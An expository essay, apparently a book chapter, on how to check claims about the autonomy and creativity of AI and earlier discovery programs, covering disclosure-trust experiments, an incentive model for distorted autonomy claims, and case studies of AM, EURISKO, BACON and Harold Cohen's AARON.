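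The label had a much larger effect on how hard people thought the author had worked. Participants typically guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write if the label named a person and 6 minutes if it named an AI. So an author who wants to be admired for working hard has reason to hide the use of AI, even from readers who would enjoy the story just as much if they knew. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the human-labelled stories, but those with a high opinion showed no such preference, so a writer addressing AI enthusiasts may have no reason to hide its use.

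*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty, profundity and worth when the paintings were labelled as AI-made. It also analyses a popular blog's online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of which were AI-made. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. The data can't show whether people like a picture because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it. In either case, an artist who doesn't disclose using AI will often get credit for human work from the people who like the picture most.

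*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured trust in the person who used AI, rather than liking for the work. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives the drop as 16% among students, 18% among investors and 20% among clients of graphic designers. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) reports a further experiment and a replication, both of which again found a loss of trust. It attributes the loss to doubts about whether the person works in a normal way, is committed to the job, and is offering their own judgement. Confirmation by the original team is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, although the writing experiments point in the same direction.

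*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing with 40 participants, found that disclosing AI use did not always lower readers' trust, though their wish for more detail could conflict with their trust in the article. Some publishers may still prefer not to take the risk. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, the editor-in-chief of Business Insider told journalists that they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. The experiments would predict such a policy, but they can't show that fear of losing readers was the reason for it.

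Staying silent about using AI is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when someone else exposes it. In a summary for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they suggest that being upfront may be the better policy after all. That depends on the odds of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 45 (the second figure is invented). Someone who stays silent and has a one-in-ten chance of exposure loses 4.5 points on average. With these figures, disclosure is the better policy only when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

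### The same figure for investors and for safety rules

AI companies can have reasons to overstate and understate their models' autonomy at the same time. Several have published safety frameworks that promise extra safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability, including at automating AI research. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, the company would need strong security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

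If a company reports that AI now does 40% of its research, investors may expect it to improve its models faster than its rivals can. But the people who apply its safety framework may have to ask whether the company has crossed the threshold for safeguards, which cost money and may delay a release.

The company can satisfy both audiences without giving a false number. It can tell investors what share of its code AI wrote, a broad measure, and then decide that no model has fully replaced a researcher, a narrow one. Both statements may be true, so a checker should compare them and ask what work the researchers still do, especially if the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold.

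Companies don't always choose the answer that is easier for them. In May 2025 Anthropic was concerned that its model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, and it applied stricter safeguards before it had established that the model needed them. A cynic could reply that warning about a model's power also advertises the model. The same act can fit more than one motive, so motives alone are not enough to judge a company's claims.

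### An illustrative model of distortion

A simple model with invented numbers can show how these incentives interact with the risk of getting caught. Let *d* be the distortion in a claim, which is zero if the claim is accurate, positive if it overstates autonomy and negative if it understates it. The scale is arbitrary because autonomy has no natural unit.

The claimant gains *b* for each unit of distortion. With probability *p*, someone detects the distortion and the claimant pays a penalty of *cd*²/2, where *c* measures how severe the penalty is. Squaring *d* means that a distortion twice as large brings a penalty four times as large. On average, the claimant can expect:

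> net gain = *bd* − *pcd*²/2

A little more distortion adds to the gain at the rate *b* and to the expected penalty at the rate *pcd*. The claimant does best where the two rates are equal, which gives:

> best distortion = *b*/(*pc*)

With *b* = 10, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 100, the best distortion is 10/(0.2 × 100) = 0.5. Doubling either the chance of detection, *p*, or the penalty, *c*, halves it to 0.25. The sign of *b* gives the direction, so a claimant with *b* = −10 would understate by 0.5.

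In the model, a company can also stray further from the truth when it can tell each audience something different. Suppose each unit of overstatement gains a company 10 from investors and loses it 6 because of safety rules. If it must make one public statement to both audiences, its overall *b* is 4 and it overstates by 0.2. If it can address them separately, with the same *p* and *c*, it overstates by 0.5 to investors and understates by 0.3 to the people who apply the rules.

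In this model, a distortion of 0.1 gains 1 and carries an expected penalty of only 0.1, so everyone with a motive should exaggerate at least slightly. This conclusion follows from squaring *d* and may be wrong, because some audiences stop trusting a person over any lie, however small. If detection also carried a fixed penalty of 20, the claimant would expect to lose another 4 for any distortion. Distortion yields a net gain of at most 2.5 with the original numbers, so the claimant would do best to tell the truth.

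The model leaves out claimants who distort without meaning to. Some deceive themselves about whose idea it was, and others never knew what a colleague did to the output. A higher chance of detection won't deter them, because they think they have nothing to hide. The press can also distort a claim. A newspaper may gain readers by leaving the mathematician out of a headline, whatever the mathematician wanted, so a checker should find the claimant's own words before asking about the claimant's motives.

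### What a motive proves

A motive to distort doesn't show that a claim is false, because honest claimants often have the same motive. Google DeepMind gains if people believe that Aletheia works without help, whether or not it does. The transcripts can help settle whether the claim is true.

A checker can use the claimant's motive to decide where to look first. If the claimant gains by overstating, the checker should look for human work that the account leaves out, such as discarded attempts or corrections by staff. If the claimant gains by understating, the saved prompts and the machine's unedited drafts are more useful. A claim that goes against the claimant's interest deserves somewhat more trust. For instance, the Aletheia team graded one paper as primarily human even though Aletheia had found a better bound than any person had, which is hard to explain as a bid for publicity. But several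 of the people who chose that grade are mathematicians, and pride in their own field may have given them a reason to understate the machine's part.

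## Checking what the programmers built in: AM, EURISKO and BACON

A program's result can depend on knowledge that people built in before the run, even if nobody intervenes during it. Someone who watches only the run will miss this help. AM, EURISKO and BACON, three discovery programs from the 1970s and 1980s, are good practice for finding it because their developers described at length what they had built in, and other researchers spent years arguing over those descriptions.

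### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that proposes mathematical concepts and conjectures but doesn't try to prove them. It starts with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and union. Each concept has about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, and most of them start empty. AM fills them using some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule is that if AM finds very few examples of a concept, it should consider a less restrictive version.

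AM keeps its possible tasks on an agenda. When a rule proposes a task, it also attaches a reason with a numerical rating, *R*. Apart from scaling, AM ranks the tasks by this formula:

> priority = √(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Here *A* is the worth of the kind of action, *F* the worth of the blank that AM would fill in, and *C* the worth of the concept. AM repeatedly carries out the task with the highest priority, which often adds new tasks to the agenda. Lenat chose the weights, though he reports that the exact form of the formula made little difference.

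AM has no numbers at the start. It reaches the primes like this:

1. AM looks for examples of equal sets and finds few, so it generalises "equal" to "has the same length as".
2. A rule called CANONIZE replaces every item in a list with the same token, T. The lists (A B C) and (X Y Z) both become (T T T), which can stand for the number three.
3. AM defines multiplication. One way is to replace each item in a list with a complete copy of a second list and then merge the copies. A list of three items and a list of four give a list of twelve.
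4. Another rule recommends looking at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication leads AM to the divisors of a number.
5. A rule about extreme cases sends AM to look for numbers with very few divisors. It finds none with no divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 examples with two and 11 with three.
6. All the numbers with three divisors are squares, and their square roots all have exactly two divisors. For example, 49 has three and 7 has two. AM raises the interest score of the numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user types in a name for them, "Primes".

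AM then produced the conjecture that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, which is correct and fundamental. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and printed a warning that it would be "cute but useless". Lenat traces this warning to one of AM's rules, though it looks like mathematical taste. When AM created the concept of primes, the rule attached a note that conjectures linking them to multiplication or division would probably be useful, whereas Goldbach's conjecture is about addition.

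Lenat wrote that AM had rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems, but that it had found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. Other people expected more. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep".

Lenat also disclosed that he had "touched up" some of AM's wording in the session he printed and cut tasks he considered tangential. One gap is visible where the numbering jumps from Task 67 to Task 79. He expected readers to suspect that he had tuned the starting knowledge to produce this one chain of discoveries. He answered that AM used the same general rules repeatedly, and that he had thought it unfair to include a rule that could help in only one situation.

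The step from sets to numbers fits that answer least well. Haase, who examined AM closely and rebuilt part of it, reports that AM used CANONIZE only once, to make that step. The rule is described as general, but the working version could recognise only a few kinds of grouping that Lenat had fixed in advance, and it could do nothing further with its own output. Lenat also supplied the name "Numbers" for what was, in AM, a class of lists filled with Ts. The later step to primes is better evidence for the program, because Lenat describes AM using the rule about extreme cases in many other places.

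### What Ritchie and Hanna found

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique also titled *AM*, tried to work out from Lenat's published account how the program ran. They agreed that its performance was impressive but objected that the techniques behind it were obscure. Lenat answered many of their points in detail and conceded a good number.

Ritchie and Hanna first examined how AM chose what to do. Lenat had written that AM repeatedly takes the top task from the agenda and tries to carry it out, and added, "This is the whole control structure!" Ritchie and Hanna pointed to rules that did not fit this description. Some applied only after AM had tried something else, so the program had to record its earlier attempts. Lenat explained that AM kept a detailed trace of its work on the current task and went through the relevant rules twice. He also confirmed their guess about the rules that suggest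 new tasks. These were in a separate list, and AM ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task fell below a threshold.

Lenat maintained that he had described the control structure correctly and that only some of the rules were complicated. But his one-sentence description omits the mechanism that refills the agenda when AM runs out of promising tasks, which is surely part of how AM selects its tasks.

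Lenat's appendix lists 242 rules separately, but he had often coded several as a single block. Counting each block as one rule, AM had about 150, some very large. Some of the listed rules are too vague to program from the page. Rule 218 applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", and Rule 129 replaces a value with a "very similar" one. Someone had to decide what counted as similar, and a good choice could account for much of a discovery.

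Rule 2 raises the priority of any task that involves something the user has recently mentioned. Lenat writes that the user never redirected AM during the printed session. But if naming a concept counts as mentioning it, typing "Primes" may have pushed AM towards further work on primes.

The most serious gap concerned how AM wrote and tested small pieces of code to represent new concepts. Lenat agreed that the obscure passages here were central to how AM worked, and said they contained knowledge about programming, not mathematics. If so, he had not hidden the primes in the code, but his readers could not check this. They were also likely to credit the heuristics with work that the code-writing had done.

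### Three explanations of AM's success

In 1976 Lenat credited the heuristics with AM's success and blamed its later decline on the difficulty of inventing new heuristics for the new concepts it created. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's reply to Ritchie and Hanna's critique in the same journal issue, put much more weight on how AM represented its concepts.

AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a programming language built around lists. Suppose we define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of the first list equals the rest of the second. If we delete the condition that the first items match, the definition only checks whether both lists run out together. It then tests for equal length, which is a first step toward counting.

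Deletions and substitutions of this kind usually ruin a program. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), attributes AM's high rate of useful results to a deep relationship between LISP and mathematics, which meant that small changes to the code for one mathematical concept often produced another. The same changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. For example, deleting the condition from "if a concept has very few examples, generalise it" leaves a rule that generalises every concept.

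By this explanation, John McCarthy, who designed LISP, also helped AM. Lenat writes that McCarthy had engineered ties to the foundations of mathematics into the language. McCarthy was not trying to help a program find prime numbers, but his design still helped AM do so. Lenat and Brown also conceded that any system that produced enough short LISP programs would produce some that an observer could read as mathematical concepts. They thought this property of LISP was interesting in itself and that researchers should look for other languages that had it.

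Three years later, Dietterich (1987) complained in *Lenat's AM program* that nobody had tested either explanation. He made the same complaint about a third, which Lenat had since proposed with Edward Feigenbaum, that programs like AM stall because they lack an enormous stock of common knowledge. Dietterich suspected that all three were wrong. He hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts led into a region so full of interesting mathematics that a program could find plenty of it without clever guidance. He also said that AM very rarely changed the code of its concepts directly, which, if true, undermines the explanation based on LISP.

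Dietterich had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon who had designed a set of operators and applied them by brute force. The operators produced addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations without altering the internal code of the starting concepts. Dietterich's list of what they found does not include primes, so the result covers only part of AM's path. Similar evidence comes from one of Lenat's own experiments, in which AM alternated between its best task and a randomly chosen one. AM ran about half as fast and no longer looked like a rational researcher to the person watching. The ranking of tasks may therefore have contributed more to AM's reputation than to its discoveries, although Lenat's rules had already built the agenda from which AM chose its tasks.

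Even if AM worked by brute force, a person who chose operators that led quickly to arithmetic would have contributed a good deal to the results. Under each of these explanations, people would deserve credit for something, whether rules of thumb, a programming language or a set of operators. More than ten years after AM, nobody had done the experiments to decide between the explanations.

### EURISKO and the 60/40 split

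Lenat designed EURISKO, AM's successor, to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. He tried it in eight fields, and its best-known success came in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Lenat writes that nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played before the 1981 tournament.

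Before EURISKO's first simulated battle, people entered 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage, screens and so on. Each took about half a page, for a total of about 73 pages. Lenat added three heuristics for running simulations and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program also had operators for changing the number, size and weapons of the ships.

EURISKO then ran for 1,300 hours of computing time, altering the fleets, making them fight and trying to extract design rules from the results. About every 12 hours of machine time, or roughly a hundred times in all, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He concluded that "the final crediting of the win should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and added that "neither party could have won alone".

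Developers rarely claim the larger share of the credit for a famous machine success, and Lenat gained little by doing so, which makes his statement more credible. The figure is hard to use because Lenat doesn't explain what he was measuring. He gives it straight after describing his reviews, so he may not have counted the 73 pages.

The starting fleet had twenty big ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one enormous weapon. The winning fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most of the human entrants brought about twenty big ships, and the game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that this kind of fleet was best. Lenat's starting fleet was close to this conventional design, so he can't have supplied the winning one at the start.

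EURISKO found some designs by accident. In one simulation, the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. EURISKO then made a rule of including one such ship. It also used a quirk in how the game counted crew. Each hit reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

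Lenat calls such findings loopholes in the game's rules and says few of them would apply to a real navy. This evidence fits the claim that EURISKO discovered how to exploit the 1981 rules, using concepts that people supplied and with regular pruning by Lenat, but not the claim that it mastered naval strategy.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed it and named it after Francis Bacon. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law, which connects a planet's distance from the Sun with the time it takes to orbit. Kepler had been looking for such a connection since the 1590s and published the law in 1619.

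The earliest version of BACON can reach the law with three rules:

- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, report a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them.

In the table below, *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *P* is the number of years it takes to complete an orbit. These are modern values.

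| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.5237 | 1.8808 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

BACON starts with columns for each planet's distance from the sun (*D*) and orbital period (*P*). They rise together, so it divides *D* by *P*. The new column falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. This column rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies them as well. The result, *D*³/*P*², is almost exactly 1 for every planet. That this ratio is constant is Kepler's third law.

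The constant is 1 only because we measured in Earth distances and years. In kilometres and days it would be a different number, but the columns would rise and fall in the same way and BACON would take the same steps. Because Jupiter's value is 1.001, somebody also has to tell the program how close to constant is close enough.

BACON arrived at the cube of the distance and the square of the period in three steps by following the trends in its data table. Nobody had specified those powers, and the same rules can find other laws. The program therefore did some of the work, but the table contained only two columns of numbers, both of which belonged in the answer.

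### Who chose the columns

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected to BACON and related programs. Their objection, as restated by Battleday and Gershman (2024) in *Artificial intelligence for science*, is that the programs succeed because their developers, who know the answer, have included only the relevant data and arranged it so that the heuristics can easily extract the solution.

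The planetary table supports them. The column for *D* gives distances from the Sun, and the Earth has its own row, so whoever made the table had already accepted that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. The table gives one average distance for each planet, though the true distance changes during an orbit. It also leaves out brightness, colour, size and the tilt of the orbits, so BACON did not have to decide which of these mattered, as Kepler did.

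Simon and his colleagues never claimed that BACON covered the whole of discovery. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) presents it as a model of one part of science, alongside three programs for other parts. GLAUBER looks for laws in words instead of numbers, such as "acids react with alkalis to form salts". STAHL works out what substances consist of, and DALTON builds models of their structure. The paper's stated goal is to find methods sufficient for making such discoveries, not to explain the historical details. The researchers planned to connect the four programs so that the output of one could direct the search of another. This plan reflected Simon's view that discovery is ordinary problem-solving, and that choosing a problem or a representation is a further search that researchers can also program.

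This reply is partly right. Kepler also built on earlier work, inheriting a Sun-centred system from Copernicus and observations from Tycho Brahe. And the step that BACON performs isn't trivial for people. When Simon and Yulin Qin gave university students the planetary figures without saying what they described, only some found the law. But those who did took far less time than Kepler, which suggests that choosing the columns was most of the work. Connecting four programs wouldn't settle this, because people also chose the inputs to the other three. The reply shows that BACON's developers described its task fairly, but it doesn't justify a headline such as "computer rediscovers Kepler's law" that doesn't mention the table.

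A dispute in 1989 shows how an argument can depend on leaving the table out. Some sociologists of scientific knowledge, particularly those who followed what they called the strong programme, held that social causes play a part in everything scientists believe, including their true beliefs. The philosopher Peter Slezak argued that BACON refuted them. He reasoned that a computer has no career, class interests or colleagues to please, so if it can still arrive at Kepler's law, social causes can't be necessary for scientific discovery.

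Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and others replied mainly that BACON depended on society through the people who used it. Scientists and programmers had selected and cleaned the data using what their community already knew, and people had to recognise the final column as a law of planetary motion.

Collins's side had the stronger argument about BACON. Slezak's argument depends on a program that works independently of people from the start, and BACON does so only once the table exists. This doesn't mean the sociologists were right about science in general, because the three rules give the same result whoever applies them, and nothing in the dispute shows that the arithmetic has a social cause. Both sides were arguing about the whole of discovery, using a program that performed one part of it.

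### Five tests for built-in knowledge

A checker can draw five tests for other systems from the arguments over these programs. The first requires only the published account, but most of the others require running or rebuilding the program.

The first step is to list the inputs and mark any that only someone who already knew the answer would have chosen. Battleday and Gershman do this for STAHLp, a later relative of STAHL that "discovers" the role of oxygen. Its developers gave it two statements from eighteenth-century chemistry. One was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed escaped during burning. The other was that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together, the statements imply that each substance contains the other, and the program resolves this contradiction by adding oxygen to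 the first statement.

Chemists of the period had many more observations, often inconsistent, and Battleday and Gershman think that including more of them might have changed the program's conclusion. STAHLp could also treat a gas as an ingredient, an idea that Lavoisier had to introduce, and it rejected any reaction in which something turned into nothing, though many chemists then believed that substances could vanish. A program can still have value when its input gives away part of the answer, but the claimant must credit people with that part and claim only the rest for the machine.

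The next test is to give the program the same facts in another form. For BACON, we can replace each planet's orbital period with the interval between one line-up with the Sun and the next of the same kind, which an observer on Earth can time directly. From Mercury outwards, leaving out the Earth, the intervals are about 0.32, 1.60, 2.14, 1.09 and 1.04 years. They rise and then fall as distance from the Sun increases, so neither of BACON's rules about trends applies and the search stops at the first step. An astronomer who accepts the Copernican system can convert these intervals into orbital periods, but BACON's three rules can't. This failure shows that the person who made the conversion supplied something essential.

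BACON.6, which Langley and colleagues described in 1984, did better with gases. They gave it temperatures in degrees Celsius, although the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas is simplest on a scale that starts at absolute zero. The program's result amounts to *PV* = 8.32*N*(*T* + 273), where *N* is the quantity of gas. It found the 273, the shift between the two scales, from the data. People still helped, because a user has to tell BACON.6 what forms a law may take. One of the forms was *y* = *ax* + *b*, and without a constant like *b* the program could not have expressed the shift.

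A checker can also add irrelevant variables, to find out how much the program depended on being given only relevant ones. Suppose we number the planets from 1 to 6, starting at Mercury, and give BACON these numbers with the periods. Both columns rise, so BACON divides the number by the period. This ratio falls steadily as the number rises, so BACON multiplies the two, which gives about 4.2, 6.5, 9.0, 8.5, 2.1 and 1.2. Those values rise and then fall, and BACON stops without finding a false law. It passes this small test, though it has wasted two steps.

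BACON.6 tries every combination of the values it receives, so three variables with three values each require 27 measurements. Adding ten irrelevant variables with three values each would raise the number to about 1.6 million. The program might still find the gas law, but no laboratory would make that many measurements. If a system succeeds only after people have removed the irrelevant variables, deciding what was relevant was a human contribution and may have been the largest one.

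Trying a program in a new domain shows whether its built-in knowledge is as general as the claimant believes. Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry to AM and reported that it was almost as productive there as with sets and numbers, but noted that its geometric conjectures were worse because it could not picture a figure. EURISKO had an unplanned test when the Traveller organisers changed their rules for 1982. Many of its best designs became illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One heuristic, which recommended nearly extreme solutions, soon led EURISKO to a ship with almost no defence that filled a key role in the new fleet.

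EURISKO did less well in mathematics, the first subject Lenat gave it, where it devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested this was because great minds had already explored elementary mathematics so thoroughly. The program's successes in other domains may still be correct and impressive, but the failure shows that some of that success came from the fit between the program and the subject, which people usually arranged, knowingly or not.

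The last test is to rebuild the program from its published description. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work had built on AM and that its behaviour was difficult to replicate or extend. When a competent attempt fails, the description must have left out something the result depends on. The failure doesn't show whether the missing part was a hint about the answer or a routine piece of engineering that the author forgot to mention. Haase's partial rebuilding was more informative, because it led him to a particular rule, CANONIZE, and to the reason AM could use it only once.

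Having the original code is better still. Lenat kept his files under a password until his death in 2023, after which enthusiasts found the source code of both programs in a public archive. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, someone has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". Running the old code successfully can't prove that Lenat's description was complete, since the code includes whatever he left out of the description. But researchers could now use AM's code to count how often the program altered the LISP definitions of its concepts, a point on which Dietterich and Lenat gave different accounts.

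## Checking what "the program decides" means: AARON and the Belamy portrait

AM's remark that Goldbach's conjecture was "cute but useless" looked like taste until Lenat pointed to the rule that produced it. When someone writes that a program decides, imagines or wants something, a checker can likewise replace the verb with the operation it stands for, such as applying a rule, calculating a position or drawing a random number. If the claimant can't name an operation, the claim can't be tested yet.

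Harold Cohen, a successful British painter, worked on a drawing program called AARON from about 1973 until his death in 2016. His writing is good material for practice because he freely used words that imply agency, but also explained the program in enough detail for a reader to replace most of them with descriptions of what it did.

### How AARON made a drawing

In 1979 AARON had about 300 rules, each with a list of conditions and an action to carry out when those conditions held. It started every drawing with a blank sheet and had no stock of shapes to copy. According to Harold Cohen, in *What is an Image?*, it worked roughly like this:

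1. Rules for the drawing as a whole settle how to begin and when to stop.
2. Other rules develop one figure at a time. If the last figure was open, for example, and the page already has enough open figures and enough free space, the next figure will be closed.
3. Another part of the program finds room on the page. It can cancel a planned figure if the space is too small or the wrong shape.
4. For each line, the program sets a starting point, an end point and the direction of the pen at both. It then steers the pen towards a series of temporary signposts in between.
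5. The program notes what now occupies each square of a coarse grid, and the rules consult this grid before the next step.

AARON had no camera, so this internal record was its only source of information about what it had drawn. The program could not tell a good drawing from a bad one, and as late as 2010 Cohen was still trying to work out how it might assess its own pictures.

AARON used randomness throughout, but within limits. For example, a closed loop had two sides 50% of the time and three sides 32% of the time. When Cohen added a new choice to the program, he usually began with wide limits and narrowed them until the range was quite small.

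Even the wobble in AARON's lines came from random numbers. Harold Cohen's son Paul, a computer scientist, rebuilt the line-drawing method from an old strip of printout that turned up in 2023. The program draws each line in short segments. Each segment starts where the last one ended and is drawn toward the target, but off course by a random angle. The program allows smaller errors as the pen gets close, so the line wanders and recovers, much as a hand-drawn line does. A computer could have drawn the line straight, but Harold Cohen added the errors because he wanted viewers to read the corrections as signs of intention.

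When AARON drew in public in Kassel and Amsterdam in 1977, most visitors first assumed that the "real" artist had made the drawings beforehand and fed them to the machine. Once someone had corrected them, they talked about the machine as if it were a human artist with a witty personality. They went from giving the program too little credit to giving it too much, though they hadn't learned any of its rules in the meantime.

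Cohen's own vocabulary encouraged this. Cohen (1982) told a scientific audience about AARON's "education". In *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, Cohen (1994) described what the program "wanted to do" and the three-dimensional world it "imagined". We can replace each of these words.

| Cohen's wording | Operation |
|---|---|
| AARON "decides" on a figure | Rules compare their conditions with the record of the page. Where several options remain, a random number picks one. |
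| What AARON "wanted to do" | The action that a rule has selected, which the program checks against the grid. |
| An "imagined" world | The program calculates where points on a body lie in space and projects them onto a flat plane. |
| AARON's "education" | Cohen wrote more rules. AARON could not change its own. |

The replacements also show where people helped. Cohen took the points for the "imagined" bodies from medical illustrations of the skeleton, measuring each one. He also wrote the rules that determined which part of a body hid another. For example, if the left wrist is nearer the viewer than the elbow, the elbow is nearer than the shoulder, and the wrist lies across the chest, the program draws the arm before the torso. Someone who reads that AARON "knew" the arm was in front would not guess that Cohen had worked out the geometry.

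### What the random numbers did

The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy thought Cohen's language concealed the role of randomness in AARON. In Literary Hub's *What Are We Saying When We Call an Algorithm 'Creative'?* (2019), he writes that it took some digging in the code to discover what AARON's "making decisions" meant. Cohen had made a random number generator central to the process. Du Sautoy adds that people who make computer art are often reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work.

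Cohen was open about his program's use of randomness. His 1979 paper has a section on it, where he calls randomness "an active decision-making principle throughout the program" and gives some of the percentages. So du Sautoy's finding describes the program correctly but does not show that Cohen deceived anyone.

Random numbers are only half of the mechanism. If we replaced every random choice in the 1979 program with its most common or middle option, AARON would plan the same drawing every time, but the rules would still keep its figures apart. If we kept the random numbers and removed the rules, we would get scribble. Saying "a random number generator decided" is therefore about as incomplete as saying "AARON decided".

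The finding does weaken a stronger claim, that AARON weighed one option against another. Cohen aimed to define a range in which any choice "will do exactly as well as any other choice", which gave AARON no basis for preferring one option within it. Cohen had already done the weighing when he set the limits. He also knew how the results would look to visitors, and wrote that AARON took full advantage of their predispositions and "does nothing to disabuse them".

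Removing the randomness would not turn such a choice into deliberation either. Simon Colton, whose work on programs that "frame" their art we discussed earlier, used no random numbers to set the mood of his portrait program, the Painting Fool. The program scanned articles in that day's Guardian, and sometimes the news was so gloomy that it sent sitters away with a message saying it had used no random numbers. We can rewrite "it was not in the mood to paint" as "the words in the article met a condition for refusing". This gives the visitor a reason for the refusal, which a random draw would not. But Colton chose to make the mood depend on the news, and du Sautoy reports that Colton gave the program only a 10% stake in the results.

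### Who did the colouring

"AARON's paintings" covers several divisions of labour.

| Period | Who or what chose the colours | Who or what applied them |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s and 1980s | Cohen | Mostly Cohen, by hand |
| About 1992 | The program, using Cohen's rules | Cohen, copying the screen onto canvas |
| Mid-1990s | The program | A painting machine that Cohen built |
| 2000s | The program | A printer |
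| 2010 | The program, then Cohen | A printer, then Cohen in oil paint |

Cohen's accounts conflict on when the breakthrough came. In a talk, *Driving the Creative Machine*, he placed it in the mid-1980s, just after an IBM computer had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but that match took place in 1997. The table follows his 1994 article, written much closer to the events, in which he said that colour was still an intractable problem at the end of 1990.

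Around 2006, Cohen replaced his long list of colouring rules with a procedure based on random numbers, which he describes in *The Art of Self-Assembly* (2009). The program picked three random numbers from each of three ranges (high, middle and low). It then generated a random "script" that set how often a colour took its lightness and its saturation from each range. In one script, 70% of colours had high lightness and medium saturation, 20% had medium lightness and low saturation, and 10% were high in both. The program handled hue separately.

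Most of the resulting colour schemes were usable, but few interested Cohen. So he stopped the program from generating a new script for each picture and kept a handful of scripts that he liked. A year later, in *Driving the Creative Machine* (2010), he told his audience that this one change had made AARON "an expert colorist in its own right", without mentioning that he had chosen the scripts. A fuller account would be that the program generated colour schemes at random within a structure Cohen had devised, Cohen chose among them, and the program then coloured each image without help.

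The program still decides a good deal. Cohen couldn't predict what a script would produce by reading it, and he never managed to write one that produced an effect he wanted. Some of the colour schemes, such as a range of silvery greys, were unlike anything he would have painted.

### What Cohen claimed over four decades

Harold Cohen's statements about AARON seem to contradict one another, and writers have quoted whichever suits them. Paul Cohen traces many of them in an essay on creativity for Right Click Save, an art magazine. The earliest is in *The Material of Symbols* (Cohen, 1976), where Harold Cohen wrote that if we judge by output alone, "clearly the machine is extremely creative", and that its drawings were probably as good and as original as his own. But he thought human art-making depended on continually developing one's inner picture of the world, while AARON only "plays the legal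 moves in the current game".

In 1979 Harold Cohen called AARON "a complete and functionally independent entity" and, later in the same paper, wrote "AARON is not an artist." In 1986, in a passage that the Computer Arts Society's *Case study* reproduces, he called it an autonomous intelligent entity, though "not very autonomous, or very intelligent, or very knowledgeable". He insisted it was still fundamentally different from a tool, because he worked on the program rather than with it.

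By 1999, Cohen had a stricter test for creativity. He argued that rewriting its own code would not make a program creative unless it could also change its standards for what was worth doing, which AARON could never do.

Then in 2009 Cohen wrote a version that built its shapes from small cells, each attaching to others by simple local rules, with no overall plan and no knowledge of plants or bodies. He said it was "absolutely autonomous" in the sense that a natural system is. This troubled him, because for forty years he had used "autonomy" to mean how much responsibility the program carried for the decisions that lead to a work of art. He thought a program could carry all of that responsibility only if it had a purpose and all of the knowledge and intelligence involved. The new version had none of these. His distinction is close to the one that McCormack and colleagues take from Boden, between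 a system that organises itself and one that has intentions.

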